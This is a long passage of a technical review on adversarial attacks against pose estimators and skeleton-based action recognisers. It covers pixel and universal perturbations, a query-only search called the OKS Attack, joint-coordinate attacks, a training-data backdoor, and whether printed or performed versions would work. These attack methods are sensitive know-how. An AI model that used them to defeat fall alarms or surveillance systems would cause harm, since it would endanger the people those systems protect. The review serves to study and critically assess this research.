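For a targeted attack, Shah and colleagues picked a random pose in which every joint was wrong for the photograph, then altered the photograph to lower the model's error against that pose. This is harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model places a joint in any wrong position. The targeted attack needed steps about a third as large, and even with twice as many steps, it usually disrupted the model's prediction of the original pose less. With a hundred steps at ε = 8, however, about 90%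 of the joints reached their targets.

Attacking the intermediate stages of Stacked Hourglass along with its final output also helped. After 20 steps, this raised the share of joints that reached their targets from 66.3% to 80.5% for two stages and from 60.5% to 73.0% for eight. Later stages build on earlier ones and so inherit their errors.

Joints varied widely in how easily they failed. The averages over the six models were:

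| Joint | Accuracy kept under untargeted attack | Joints moved to the chosen position under targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hip | 3.1% | 82.0% |
| Ankle | 4.8% | 56.0% |
| Knee | 5.5% | 63.6% |
| Wrist | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| Elbow | 12.8% | 62.1% |
| Shoulder | 20.0% | 68.9% |
| Head | 23.6% | 52.0% |
| Neck | 35.4% | 69.4% |

Hips were the joints most vulnerable to both untargeted and targeted attacks. Ankles were almost as vulnerable to untargeted attacks but much less vulnerable to targeted ones, so "hips and lower joints fail most easily" is a fair summary of only the untargeted results.

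Shah and colleagues suggest that the head is harder to attack because the training images are cropped around a person and the head is usually in much the same place, whereas limbs appear all over the image. This explanation, which the experiment did not test, accounts for the head and neck but not for why hips do worse than wrists, which move around far more. The order of vulnerability presumably matters more for a fall alarm, which depends on the hips and legs, than for a system that reads hand gestures.

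In photographs of several people, an attacker can also make the model detect people who aren't there. On the first thousand COCO validation images, a bottom-up model found about two people per image before the attack and 119 after ten steps at ε = 8. Its average precision, the usual COCO score, fell to less than 1% of its original value. A top-down model went from about 6.6 people per image to 12.3, and its average precision fell to 7% of its original value, although the attack targeted only its person detector. In one example, both models drew human skeletons on giraffes.

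They also attacked a network that estimates how far each joint is from the camera. Its average 3D joint error rose from 60 to 360, about the same as for a network with random parameters.

### One perturbation for every photograph

The attacks described so far fit the noise to a single photograph. Shah and colleagues also computed universal perturbations, which apply one noise pattern to every image. They ran the model on 16 training images at a time and moved the pattern by ε/200 in the direction that increased the error. At ε = 16, these patterns reduced accuracy on new photographs to 9.9% of its original level, close to the roughly 8% reached by iterative attacks fitted to each image. A pattern computed from only 2,500 of the 25,925 training images still reduced accuracy to 18%.

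Stretching the contrast made these patterns visible. Those for heatmap models showed arms, legs, heads and shoulders scattered across the image, although the calculation did not specify body parts. This is probably because a heatmap network responds to limb-like shapes wherever they appear, so faint limbs efficiently raise false peaks in any photograph. The models often returned much the same wrong skeleton for quite different photographs, and it resembled the body visible in the noise.

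The pattern for DeepPose didn't look like a body. In the 2019 version, Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that heatmap models reach their lowest error when joints are easy to see and that DeepPose does not. The test included only one regression model, so it is hard to know whether others behave the same way.

They also added each pattern to images given to the other models, which simulates an attack by someone who knows neither the target model nor the photograph. The table gives the accuracy each model kept.

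| Model | Pattern computed on the same model | Patterns computed on other models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPose | 2.8% | 69.2% |
| Stacked Hourglass, 8 stages | 8.9% | 63.6% |
| Chained Predictions | 11.0% | 78.1% |
| Attention Hourglass | 11.5% | 62.0% |
| DLCM | 12.8% | 63.5% |
| Stacked Hourglass, 2 stages | 15.7% | 65.5% |

An attacker without the right model therefore causes an average loss of 20% to 40% instead of about 90%. That could still disrupt an application, but it is well short of the "easily rendered useless" that Shah and colleagues conclude.

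DeepPose and Chained Predictions were the weakest models under white-box attack but the most resistant to patterns made using other models. The other four models all build on the hourglass design, which probably helps patterns transfer among them. In Shah and colleagues' implementations, DeepPose and Chained Predictions both use ResNet-34, and the pattern from Chained Predictions reduced DeepPose to 42%, while patterns from the hourglass models left it above 70%. For an attacker without access to the target model, success seems to depend more on how closely the target resembles the model used to make the pattern than on how fragile the target is.

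### Fewer pixels and fainter noise

Much of the later work tries to make the noise harder to see, in some cases by changing only a few pixels. *Adversarial learning for coordinate regression through k-layer penetrating representation* picks these pixels by how strongly they correlate with features inside the network, and applies the method to 2D and 3D pose estimation. *Imperceptible Local Adversarial Attacks on Human Pose Estimation* runs a preliminary attack to find the important regions, then adds noise only inside them.

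*Local imperceptible adversarial attacks against human pose estimation networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed results. The attacker has white-box access and alternates between computing noise for the image from the gradient and ranking the pixels to keep the noise only on the highest-ranked ones. The ranking combines the size of a pixel's gradient with the variation among its neighbours, because people notice changes less in busy areas such as grass or patterned cloth. In the main test, the attack changed about 10,000 pixels of a 512 by 512 image, or 3.8%, but it could change each pixel by up to ten times as much as the ordinary iterative attack used for comparison.

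The attack reduced average precision modestly, from 67.1% to 60.5% for HigherHRNet, a bottom-up model, and from 69.3% to 62.0% for ViTPose. The ordinary attack on all pixels reduced them to 46.3% and 44.5%. Even with 38% of the pixels changed, HigherHRNet remained at 53.7%. Most of the gain in invisibility came from changing few pixels. The ranking by visual busyness contributed less than the description suggests, because the main results gave it a weight of zero. When Liu and colleagues gave it the same weight as the gradient, HigherHRNet's score fell only to 63.9%.

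They tested only image files and state that the attack "cannot target the physical space". They also found that resizing the image weakens attacks, so they added the noise at the original resolution. Resizing would be unavoidable with a printed version.

By 2025, some researchers had moved from attacking models that locate joints to attacking expressive pose and shape models, which fit a 3D surface to the body, face and hands in an image. These models let a live-streamed avatar copy a performer. An earlier attack on them, TBA, used the gradient of one such model and produced plainly visible noise. In *LatentStealth*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) tried to hide the noise.

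The attack starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The attack adds slight random noise to the code before rebuilding the image, then uses the difference from the original as the starting perturbation. This perturbation tends to follow the structure of the picture instead of looking like static. The attack then refines it in three gradient steps on the pixels, increasing the model's error while penalising large changes.

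The attack raised the average error in the position of the body surface from 41 to 89 millimetres on the largest version of SMPLer-X, one of the models tested. It changed each pixel by at most 0.01, or between two and three grey levels, assuming pixel values use the usual scale of 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues' experiments are better read as white-box, although they describe an attacker who sees only the model's output and queries it three times. Each refinement uses the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels. Computing that gradient directly requires the model's parameters, and estimating it from outputs alone would take many more than three queries. Mroczek and Kepski's OKS Attack, which uses only outputs, makes up to several hundred queries per frame.

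The paper's comparisons also need care. According to the text, random noise shifts SMPLer-X's error by no more than 1%, but in the results the error rises from 41 to 47 millimetres, or 14%, under the strongest noise. On another model, Hand4Whole, the two standard gradient attacks changed the error by 0.00% on one dataset. It would be surprising if working white-box attacks had no effect, so *LatentStealth*'s advantage over them there may reflect how they were set up more than its strength. The rise from 41 to 89 millimetres does not depend on either comparison.

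Li and colleagues tested only image files. They acknowledge that they left out compression and smoothing, and that these might weaken the perturbation or remove its effect. Many live-streaming services routinely compress video, so this omission is serious even for a digital attack.

Two attacks from 2026 again target joints. Mroczek and Kepski describe the one by Chen and colleagues as designed to transfer better between pose estimators, which would help an attacker who has a different model from the target. They describe *Generating Imperceptible Perturbations to Attack Human Pose Estimation Networks*, by Mu and colleagues, as a white-box attack that uses Object Keypoint Similarity. Mroczek and Kepski don't mention printing or filming for either attack.

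### What a printed version would lose

The universal perturbations look the most promising for print. They work on more than one photograph, and their scattered limb shapes are broader than pixel noise, so blur and resizing should damage them less. Shah and colleagues list "t-shirt attacks" as future work. But every attack in the table below relies on at least two conditions that a printed pattern would not meet.

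| Attack | Pixels it may change | Fitted to one image | Limit per pixel, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, single image | all | yes | 0.25 to 32 |
| Shah and colleagues, universal | all | no | 8 or 16 |
| Liu and colleagues | about 4% | yes | 160 |
| Li and colleagues | all | yes | about 13 |

All of these attacks also assume that each value of the perturbation lands exactly on the pixel for which the attacker computed it. Shah and colleagues tested how much this matters by mirroring the noise from left to right before adding it to the photograph. Noise fitted to that photograph reduced accuracy to between 5% and 10% in its original orientation, but only to between 70% and 75% when mirrored. The universal patterns did as much damage mirrored as before.

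That result is encouraging for an attacker who wants to print the pattern, but mirroring is an unusually easy change because bodies are roughly symmetrical and developers commonly train pose estimators on mirrored photographs. A print can also appear shifted, shrunk, tilted or bent to a camera, and Shah and colleagues did not test any of these changes. Their test images were cropped around a person, so the faint limbs always appeared at about the same size and distance from the real ones, but both would vary as someone walked past a poster on a wall.

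A print also gives up control of every pixel. The universal noise covers the whole image, including the person's face and legs, where it can weaken the true peaks as well as raise false ones. A poster behind the person can do only the second. In exchange it can use much stronger contrast. In the invented example above, changing everything by 8 levels shrank the gap by 0.63. A poster that fills a tenth of the image and changes its pixels by 60 levels would achieve

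0.1 × 196,608 × 60 × 0.0000004 ≈ 0.47

if its pixels mattered as much as the average ones. That falls just short of the 0.5 required, so higher contrast can make up for much of the lost area. The linear approximation is less trustworthy for such large changes, though, and pixels on a distant wall probably influence a wrist less than pixels near the arm.

Of the conditions that pixel-level attacks rely on, very small amplitude is the one that printing preserves least. Sharif and colleagues measured an average error of 22.9 levels from printing and scanning, which is more than the whole budget of the universal patterns and many times the two or three levels that Li and colleagues report. Broad limbs in the patterns might still be recognisable if the colour errors vary slowly across the page. But Shah and colleagues report that smoothing the image also worked well as a defence against the universal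 patterns, which suggests that these patterns depend partly on fine detail and not only on the visible limbs.

The universal results therefore suggest what a printable pattern might look like, but they do not show that one would work. To test this, researchers would need to optimise a bounded pattern with EOT, print it and film it beside a moving person. They would also need to compare it with an ordinary photograph of arms and legs printed at the same size, because a pose estimator may well find joints in the photograph without any attack. Attacks on person detectors have gone further with patterns worn on the body. *UV-Attack* (2025) reports 79% success on five body-pose sequences not used in optimisation, although it tested these on generated images of people.

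## From altered video frames to a wrong action label: the OKS Attack

The attacks described so far target only the joint positions that a pose estimator outputs. A fall alarm or a coaching program uses those positions to identify an action, so a misplaced elbow matters only if it changes the action label. To test whether such errors change the label, Mroczek and Kepski altered video frames with a method they call the OKS Attack, ran a pose estimator on the altered frames and passed the estimated joints to an action recogniser.

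### A search that uses only skeletons

The attacker here sees only the skeleton that the estimator returns for each frame. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that an attacker can fool image classifiers with equally little information. The attack starts from an image of random noise that the classifier already labels differently from the original photograph. It then moves the image towards the original in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong. *IoU Attack* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2021) adapted this search to object trackers, which return a box around a moving object in each frame. It searches for noise that reduces the overlap between the tracker's boxes on the clean and altered frames.

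Mroczek and Kepski compare skeletons by OKS, the joint-by-joint similarity score, because box overlap measures joint errors poorly. For example, an estimator can swap a person's left and right arms without changing the box around them. An attacker also learns more from each query than with a classifier, because OKS can change by small amounts, while a label either changes or stays the same. The attacker can therefore rank thirty failed attempts and continue from the best one.

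For each frame, the search works as follows:

1. Run the estimator on the clean frame and keep the skeleton as the reference.
2. Add strong random noise to a copy of the frame, so that the estimated pose is badly wrong. The noisy copy gives the search a direction in which the pose generally gets worse.
3. Generate 30 random changes to the current altered frame, scaling each so that the result stays as far from the clean frame as before. Run the estimator on all 30.
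4. Keep the candidate whose skeleton scores lowest, then add a little more noise to it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 15 rounds, and start the next frame from the perturbation that results.

The candidates in a round are equally strong, so the search picks the most harmful direction rather than the largest change. Like Brendel and colleagues, Mroczek and Kepski describe in their overview a search that starts with a large perturbation and shrinks it. Their detailed steps instead add noise in each round, as the tracking attack does.

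The score for a candidate skeleton Q in frame t is

S = 0.9 · OKS(Pₜ, Q) + 0.1 · OKS(Pₜ₋₁, Q)

where Pₜ and Pₜ₋₁ are the clean skeletons in the current and previous frames. The smaller term penalises a skeleton that matches where the person was a moment earlier. Jia and colleagues tested how much such links between frames contribute. On one tracker, their full attack cut a combined accuracy score from 0.413 to 0.129. Without the previous-frame term the score fell to 0.149, and without carrying the noise forward it fell to 0.134, so nearly all of the damage came from the search within each frame. Mroczek and Kepski report no such breakdown for poses.

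They allow 2 + 2 × 15 × 30 = 902 queries per frame, so a two-second clip at 30 frames per second could take 54,120 queries.

### The test and its results

Penn Action contains 2,326 sports videos in 15 action classes, with 13 joints annotated in every frame. Mroczek and Kepski used a random 35% of its test videos, keeping the balance of classes. They attacked two top-down estimators, one built on ResNet-50 and one on the lighter MobileNetV2, and the small (S) and medium (M) versions of the single-stage YOLO-Pose. The action recogniser was PoseC3D, introduced earlier as PoseConv3D.

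The control was random noise with the same perturbation limit and the same number of queries. Pose estimators do badly on noisy images even when nobody is attacking them, so without a control, damage that any noise would cause could be mistaken for an effect of the attack. *PoseBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a ResNet-50 estimator of the same design on photographs with motion blur and two kinds of noise, and its average precision fell from 71.8% to 44.5%.

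| Estimator | Fall in OKS under attack | Action accuracy, clean | Under attack | Under random noise | Points lost to attack | Points lost to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.132 | 79.0% | 72.9% | 78.1% | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.149 | 73.5% | 66.3% | 72.4% | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| YOLO-Pose M | 0.080 | 76.8% | 69.9% | 72.5% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| YOLO-Pose S | 0.115 | 71.7% | 57.9% | 65.3% | 13.9 | 6.4 |

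Random noise accounts for nearly half of the largest loss, 13.9 points for YOLO-Pose S, and more than half of the loss for YOLO-Pose M. The search makes the clearest difference to the two top-down models, which random noise hardly affects.

The YOLO-Pose percentages all correspond to whole numbers of clips out of 375, so the test set probably had 375 clips. If so, the attack's advantage over noise is ten clips for YOLO-Pose M and 28 for YOLO-Pose S. Mroczek and Kepski give one figure per condition and no spread over repeated runs. Because the attack uses a random search, a margin of ten clips could easily change from run to run. The 28-clip margin is more convincing.

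The noise may also have been weaker than the attack, which would make it a poorer control. Both had the same limit of 10 per pixel, but Mroczek and Kepski measured the actual distortion only for the attack. Their figures imply a typical change of about 8 grey levels, assuming the usual scale of 0 to 255, so the attack came close to the limit over much of the frame. The structural similarity between clean and attacked frames was 0.68 to 0.71, where 1 means identical, and viewers would probably notice the grain.

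The drops in OKS appear to be real losses of accuracy. The search uses the estimator's own clean skeleton as its reference, but the reported scores must use the human annotations, because the top-down models score only 0.69 to 0.74 on clean frames and a skeleton compared with itself would score 1.

### How a wrong skeleton changes the label

The size of the pose error poorly predicts the loss in action accuracy. OKS fell the most for MobileNetV2, but action accuracy fell almost twice as much with YOLO-Pose S. This may be partly because OKS covers only the 13 joints annotated in Penn Action, while PoseC3D receives all the joints the estimator outputs.

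The way PoseC3D prepares its input probably matters too. Duan and colleagues divide a video into equal segments and take one frame from each, so errors in the other frames never reach the recogniser. In each frame they keep, they redraw joint k as a blurred dot:

Jₖ(i, j) = cₖ · exp(−[(i − xₖ)² + (j − yₖ)²] / 2σ²)

Here (xₖ, yₖ) is the estimated position, σ sets the width of the dot and cₖ is the estimator's confidence in the joint. A false wrist with low confidence therefore leaves only a faint dot. The OKS Attack has no access to confidence, so it cannot favour errors that would produce bright dots.

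The program then draws a single box around all the poses in the clip and scales its contents to a grid of 56 by 56 cells, so one bad frame could affect all the others. If a person's movements fit in a box 200 pixels wide, and in one frame a false wrist lands 200 pixels to the side of it, the shared box becomes 400 pixels wide. This halves the body's width throughout the clip, so its movements span 28 cells instead of 56. Mroczek and Kepski do not report how often this happened.

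A recogniser may cope better with a missing detection than with false data. *Less is More* (2026) tested this on a different joint-reading recogniser. When eight joints were missing for a whole clip and the input marked them as missing, accuracy on one test fell by about one percentage point, to 92%. When the same number of joints were filled in with zeros and presented as valid, accuracy was 53%. Copying each missing joint's position from the neighbouring joint gave 71%.

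Mroczek and Kepski also compared clips whose action label changed under attack with clips whose label did not. They conclude that pose quality fell substantially more in the clips that changed, but this holds only for ResNet-50, where OKS fell by 0.199 in those clips and 0.116 in the rest. With MobileNetV2, it fell slightly less in the clips that changed, by 0.123 against 0.134. For both models, the clips that later changed label had lower OKS before any attack, at 0.62 with ResNet-50 and 0.47 with MobileNetV2, compared with 0.76 for the others. The attack seems to work best where the pose estimates were already poor.

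A changed label is not always a new mistake. The averages for ResNet-50 imply that about 19% of clips changed label, three times the fall in accuracy, so many of those clips must have gone from one wrong label to another or from a wrong label to the right one.

PoseC3D may have been easier to mislead because it had not been trained on these videos. *PYSKL* (2022), a toolkit for joint-based recognition, lists seven datasets on which its makers trained PoseC3D, and Penn Action is not among them. Mroczek and Kepski used the recogniser without further training and translated its labels into Penn Action's categories. Duan and colleagues' own tests suggest that training on matching data helps. On gymnastics videos with joints from a weaker estimator, PoseC3D reached 86.5% after training on better joints and 90.7% after training on joints of the same quality. A recogniser trained on Penn Action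 might therefore lose fewer points under the attack, but Mroczek and Kepski leave that test to future work.

### The detector's share of the damage

The attack also disrupted the person detector in the two top-down systems. The average number of lost detections per video rose from 4.9 to 16.3 with ResNet-50 and from 8.6 to 21.6 with MobileNetV2.

To separate the two stages, Mroczek and Kepski ran the joint-finding network on attacked frames but took the boxes from either the detector's output on the clean frames or the human annotations.

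| Source of the boxes | Fall in OKS, ResNet-50 | Fall in OKS, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on attacked frames | 0.1316 | 0.1494 |
| Detector on clean frames | 0.0535 | 0.0852 |
| Human annotations | 0.0411 | 0.0712 |

Using bounding boxes from clean frames removed about 59% of the loss for ResNet-50, or (0.1316 − 0.0535) / 0.1316, and 43% for MobileNetV2. For ResNet-50, most of the attack's apparent effect on pose estimation therefore came from disrupting person detection.

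The remaining loss shows that noise also misplaces joints inside a good box, but it is less clear that the search, rather than random noise, caused this. Random noise alone lowered ResNet-50's OKS by 0.044 in the full system, and there is no random-noise control with the boxes fixed. Mroczek and Kepski also cite YOLO-Pose, which has no separate detector, as evidence that the attack reaches beyond detection, but this is weak support because YOLO-Pose still has to find the person and can fail to. However, if they reused frames that the search had optimised against the whole system, the remaining loss understates what an attacker could do by targeting only the joints.

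The ablation covers OKS but not action accuracy, so the detector's share of the wrong labels is unknown. Box errors can reduce action accuracy even without an attack. Duan and colleagues found that PoseC3D recognised gymnastics moves with 92.0% accuracy when they supplied the athlete's annotated box in every frame, 85.3% when software tracked the athlete from one annotated box, and 75.8% when a detector chose the boxes. This 16-point drop occurred in footage of halls where dozens of spectators also appear in the frame. Mroczek and Kepski used the annotated box to select the right person, which would have hidden most errors of this kind.

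The detector is therefore the obvious target for a physical attack on a top-down system, and researchers have already made printed clothing to fool detectors. A missing skeleton can interrupt action recognition, but it gives the attacker little control over which action the system reports instead.

### Why the search does not produce a print

The OKS Attack itself would be no use to that person, because it has to submit the same frame up to 902 times with different noise, and a camera never films the same instant twice. Filming 902 frames at 30 frames per second takes about half a minute, and by then the person has moved and their pose has changed.

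The attack also gives each frame its own perturbation. Reusing noise from an earlier frame gives the next search a better start, but the search then changes that noise, whereas a printed pattern stays the same. In a rough comparison, Jia and colleagues lowered a tracker's success score by 2.7 points when they added one universal perturbation to every frame, and by 19.6 points with their frame-by-frame search. The comparison is unfair to fixed patterns in general because this one was designed for image classifiers. Shah and colleagues' universal noise for pose estimators did far more damage, but they computed it with full access to the model.

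The noise would also print badly. It covers the whole frame, including the person's skin, and changes each pixel by at most 10 levels, which is less than half the average printing error that Sharif and colleagues measured.

The attack suits someone who can edit a recording before a service analyses it and query that service tens of thousands of times. An attacker might adapt the search to a printed pattern by applying each candidate to many recorded views and scoring its average effect, which would amount to EOT without gradients. With 100 views, testing the 450 candidates that the OKS Attack tries on a single frame would take 45,000 queries, about as many as the attack may already make for 50 frames. But 450 candidates may be far too few, since the pattern would have to work in all the views at once. Mroczek and Kepski did not test physical perturbations, which they list as future work.

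## Attacks on joint coordinates and whether a body could perform them

An attacker who can edit the joint sequence doesn't need to alter video frames, as the OKS Attack does, hoping that the pose estimator makes a useful mistake. *Bones of Contention* (Cao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that extract skeletons locally and send them to a cloud server for recognition, and in which an attacker could replace the skeletons. It also considers an attacker in front of the camera who changes the skeleton by moving differently.

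Several researchers suggest that their altered skeletons would also suit this second attacker. The attack would then be physical without requiring anything printed, but this depends on three separate claims: that the altered motion looks natural, that a person could perform it, and that a camera and pose estimator would recover the change from the performance. For example, a five-millimetre shift of the elbow may look natural but be impossible to reproduce on purpose.

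### Limits on bones, angles and speed

A skeleton with 25 joints in three dimensions has only 75 numbers per frame, so careless changes stand out as growing forearms or jittering knees. Three white-box attacks try to prevent this while following the recogniser's gradient. The first, CIASA, comes from *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Liu, Akhtar and Mian, 2019). The attack in *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) is meant to produce "reproducible" actions that someone could carry out under a surveillance camera. SMART, from *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021), is designed to make changes that viewers will not notice.

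Let B be the length of a bone in one frame and B′ its length after the attack. CIASA requires

B′ = B

After each gradient step it limits every joint's shift to ε along each axis. It then works outwards from the root of the skeleton, sliding each joint along its bone until the length is right and moving everything beyond that joint by the same amount. Because this repair comes after the limit, a hand or foot can end up more than ε from where it started. Zheng and colleagues tolerate a small error, since the recorded lengths are noisy anyway:

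|B′ − B| / B ≤ ε_L, with ε_L usually between 0.01 and 0.03

SMART has no fixed tolerance and adds a penalty for squared changes in bone length.

Only Zheng and colleagues limit joint angles directly. For the angle at joint b, between the bones that connect it to joints a and c, they require

(|Δa| + |Δb|) / |ab| + (|Δb| + |Δc|) / |bc| ≤ ε_J

where |Δa| is the distance joint a has moved and |ab| is the length of the bone. The left side is an approximate upper bound on the change of angle in radians, and ε_J is 0.1 to 0.2, or about 6 to 12 degrees. CIASA instead trains a second network to tell real skeletons from altered ones by the angles between their bones, and penalises skeletons that this network rejects.

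For speed, let S be the distance a joint travels from one frame to the next. Zheng and colleagues require

|S′ − S| / S ≤ ε_S, with ε_S usually 0.1 or less

CIASA penalises acceleration, which for a joint at position v′ₜ in frame t is

a′ₜ = v′ₜ₊₁ + v′ₜ₋₁ − 2v′ₜ

Wang and colleagues object that smoothing of this kind dampens jumps and other vigorous movements. SMART therefore compares the altered acceleration with the original one. Its perceptual loss is

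0.3 · [0.6 · ‖v′ − v‖² + 0.4 · ‖a′ − a‖²] + 0.7 · (bone-length penalty)

The difference matters because the speed limit doesn't restrict direction. Suppose a hand moves steadily forward by 10 mm per frame, and an attack adds a sideways step of 4.6 mm, to the left in one frame and to the right in the next. Each step is now √(10² + 4.6²) ≈ 11 mm long, which is within the 10% limit. The change also barely counts against the bone and angle limits. But at 30 frames per second the hand would shake 15 times a second, with sideways accelerations of about 8 m/s², which nobody can do. SMART's loss would penalise the shaking but not rule it out.

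### How often the attacks worked

The researchers tested mainly on NTU, a collection of 60 actions recorded with Microsoft's Kinect depth camera, and on skeletons estimated from Kinetics videos. Wang and colleagues used NTU and two motion-capture collections, HDM05 and MHAD, and counted only clips that the recogniser classified correctly before the attack. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Recogniser | Data | Any wrong label | Chosen wrong label |
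|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIASA, ε = 0.012 | ST-GCN | NTU | – | 99.6% to 99.8% |
| CIASA, ε = 0.012 | ST-GCN | Kinetics | – | 99.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues | HCN | NTU | 100% | 99.7% to 100% |
| Zheng and colleagues | HCN | Kinetics | 100% | 67.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2s-AGCN | Kinetics | 100% | 98.8% |
| SMART | average of five | HDM05 | 98.8% | 80.2% |
| SMART | average of five | MHAD | 96.7% | 71.6% |
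| SMART | average of five | NTU | 97.9% | 89.7% |

HCN is a convolutional network. ST-GCN and 2s-AGCN are graph networks, as are most of the five models that SMART attacked. CIASA always targeted the label with the lowest predicted probability, whereas SMART targeted a random one.

Getting any wrong label is easy even under fairly tight limits, but getting a chosen label can be much harder. Zheng and colleagues set a weight on the penalty for breaking the limits. When they raised this weight tenfold for HCN on one of the NTU tests, the average change in bone length fell from 3.24% to 2.27%, and success with a chosen label fell from 99.7% to 22.3%. Success with any wrong label fell only to 92.8%. The near-perfect rate for a chosen label on HCN therefore depends on changing bone lengths by slightly more than the usual tolerance. Their motivating example, a kick that the system records as drinking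 water, needs a chosen label.

An attacker who doesn't know the recogniser would also depend on the change transferring from another model. Sequences that CIASA computed on ST-GCN fooled 2s-AGCN 88.4% of the time. SMART's sequences for 2s-AGCN fooled three other recognisers about 98% of the time but a fourth, MSG3D, only 3.1%. Zheng and colleagues' attacks on HCN succeeded against 2s-AGCN at most 22% of the time.

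### Whether the motion looks natural

SMART provides the most careful evidence from viewers. Wang and colleagues showed 41 people moving skeletons from HDM05 and MHAD. Participants chose the original label over the recogniser's wrong one 93.3% of the time, so the attack rarely changed what the action appeared to be. In a harder test, participants saw the original motion beside a second one and judged whether the second had been changed. They failed to notice the attack 81.9% of the time.

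The results behind that average vary widely between recognisers. In a comparison on HDM05, SMART's changes went unnoticed 90% of the time against ST-GCN but only 42% against HRNN, an older recurrent network. CIASA did as well as SMART against ST-GCN, worse against HRNN (32%) and much worse against 2s-AGCN (49%, compared with SMART's 81%). Wang and colleagues attribute most of CIASA's failures to broken motion dynamics. The size of a joint shift is a poor guide to whether people will notice it. Wang and colleagues found that viewers preferred SMART's motions to those of an attack that limited only the size of the shifts, even though SMART moved the joints further.

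Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, argue that earlier attacks visibly degrade motion, and that noisy datasets have hidden this. Following the recogniser's gradient towards a different label often makes the motion less like anything a body normally does. Their attack uses a diffusion model, a generative network that learns what natural motions look like by removing noise from them. At each step, the attack denoises the original motion under its true label and the altered motion under a random wrong label, then uses the difference between the two results to adjust the altered motion. It needs only the recogniser's decision, which it uses to determine when to stop.

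They measured quality by averaging the fourth derivative of joint position over time, reasoning that muscles produce smooth movement. Lower values mean smoother motion. They compared their attack with SMART on recognisers defended by adding random noise to the input.

| Data | SMART, success | SMART, roughness | Chang and colleagues, success | Chang and colleagues, roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
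| 100STYLE (clean motion capture) | 34.2% | 111.3 | 100% | 16.4 |
| HDM05 | 72.9% | 991.5 | 99.8% | 184.5 |
| NTU | 67.6% | 403.9 | 100% | 395.8 |

The difference is large on clean data but almost disappears on NTU, because the original NTU recordings already jitter. Wang and colleagues had left NTU out of their viewer studies for the same reason. A claim that an altered NTU skeleton looks natural therefore means little, since the skeleton only has to look as natural as a jittery original.

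The HDM05 results are harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that viewers usually missed SMART's changes on that dataset. The difference may be partly because Chang and colleagues attacked defended recognisers and allowed 2,000 steps, while the original tests allowed 300. When they averaged SMART's gradient over the random noise (a form of EOT) against one defended recogniser, its success rose from 42.7% to 81.0%, but its roughness also rose from 97.7 to 341.4. The fourth derivative may also pick up fast jitter that people overlook, because doubling a wobble's frequency multiplies it by 16. Whether SMART looks natural seems to depend on how hard the recogniser is to fool. Chang and colleagues did not test CIASA or the 2020 attack, though neither has better evidence of looking natural than SMART does.

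Their own attack has a different weakness. Volunteers were worst at telling that its motions had been attacked, but were not asked which action the motions showed. An attack that pulls a motion towards natural examples of another class could produce a real example of that class, and the recogniser would then be right to change its label. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Chang and colleagues did not test for this.

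### Whether a person could perform it

None of these four studies had a person perform an altered motion. Zheng and colleagues take their limits on bones, angles and speed as evidence that a person could reproduce the motions, and they present pictures of the altered skeletons as further evidence. Pictures can show that a pose is anatomically possible, but not that someone could deliberately match it in every frame. Chang and colleagues also infer from their smoothness score that people could perform their motions.

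Any motion a body can perform must meet these limits, and they exclude many motions that it can't. But some impossible motions meet them too, such as the hand that shakes 15 times a second. The limits also don't account for balance or the forces between the feet and the floor.

Precision is probably the bigger obstacle. Each attack computes small frame-by-frame changes to one recording, so a person would have to repeat the recorded movement almost exactly while adding the changes. Two kicks by the same person would ordinarily differ by much more than many of these changes. A remedy similar to EOT would be to optimise one change over many performances by people of different builds and speeds, but none of the attacks does this. SMART also makes the largest changes to the fastest-moving joints, which are presumably the hardest to place accurately.

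In *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) also object that a performer would struggle to match the exact joint positions used in earlier work. They did record people with a Kinect, but for a different kind of attack, which adds examples of a trigger movement, such as bending sideways, to the recogniser's training data under a label the attacker chooses. The recogniser then gives that label to anyone who makes the movement. The performer doesn't need to be precise because the recogniser has learned to respond to a coarse movement, but the attacker needs access to the training data.

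### Whether a camera would recover it

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing the third claim. They used a version of CIASA that changes only selected joints and allows larger shifts towards the ends of the limbs. In their example, it alters only the legs, so someone cheering with their arms still appears to be cheering. They then rendered 240 clean skeleton sequences and their altered versions as videos of realistic people with varied clothes, backgrounds and lighting. VNect, a 3D pose estimator, recovered the joints from the videos, and ST-GCN used those joints to label the action.

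ST-GCN correctly classified 53.3% of the clean videos and 38.9% of the altered ones. (The second figure does not match any whole number of clips out of 240, so some may have been left out.) Its published accuracy on the full NTU test was 88.3%, so rendering and re-estimation seem to have lowered accuracy by about 35 points, and the attack by another 14.

Some of the change evidently survived pose estimation, but it is less clear that the computed details mattered. The leg movements in this version were large enough to see, and there was no control with equally large, arbitrary leg movements. In the one example that Liu and colleagues describe in detail, the recovered skeleton was mislabeled, but not with the label the attack had aimed for. The rendered body also followed the altered joints exactly, as only a perfect performer could. The test is good evidence that a visible change can survive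 pose estimation, but it does not support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker could mimic the motion in the real world.

Smaller changes have to compete with the estimator's own errors. The average bound on angle change in Zheng and colleagues' attack on 2s-AGCN was 0.094 radians in one of the NTU tests. Take an elbow between two bones of 250 mm each, and suppose that all three joints move by the same distance d. The angle formula then gives

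4d / 250 = 0.094, so d ≈ 6 mm

Li and colleagues reported an error of 41 mm for the largest version of SMPLer-X on clean images. That error is for points on the body's surface, so it is only a rough estimate of the estimator's joint error.

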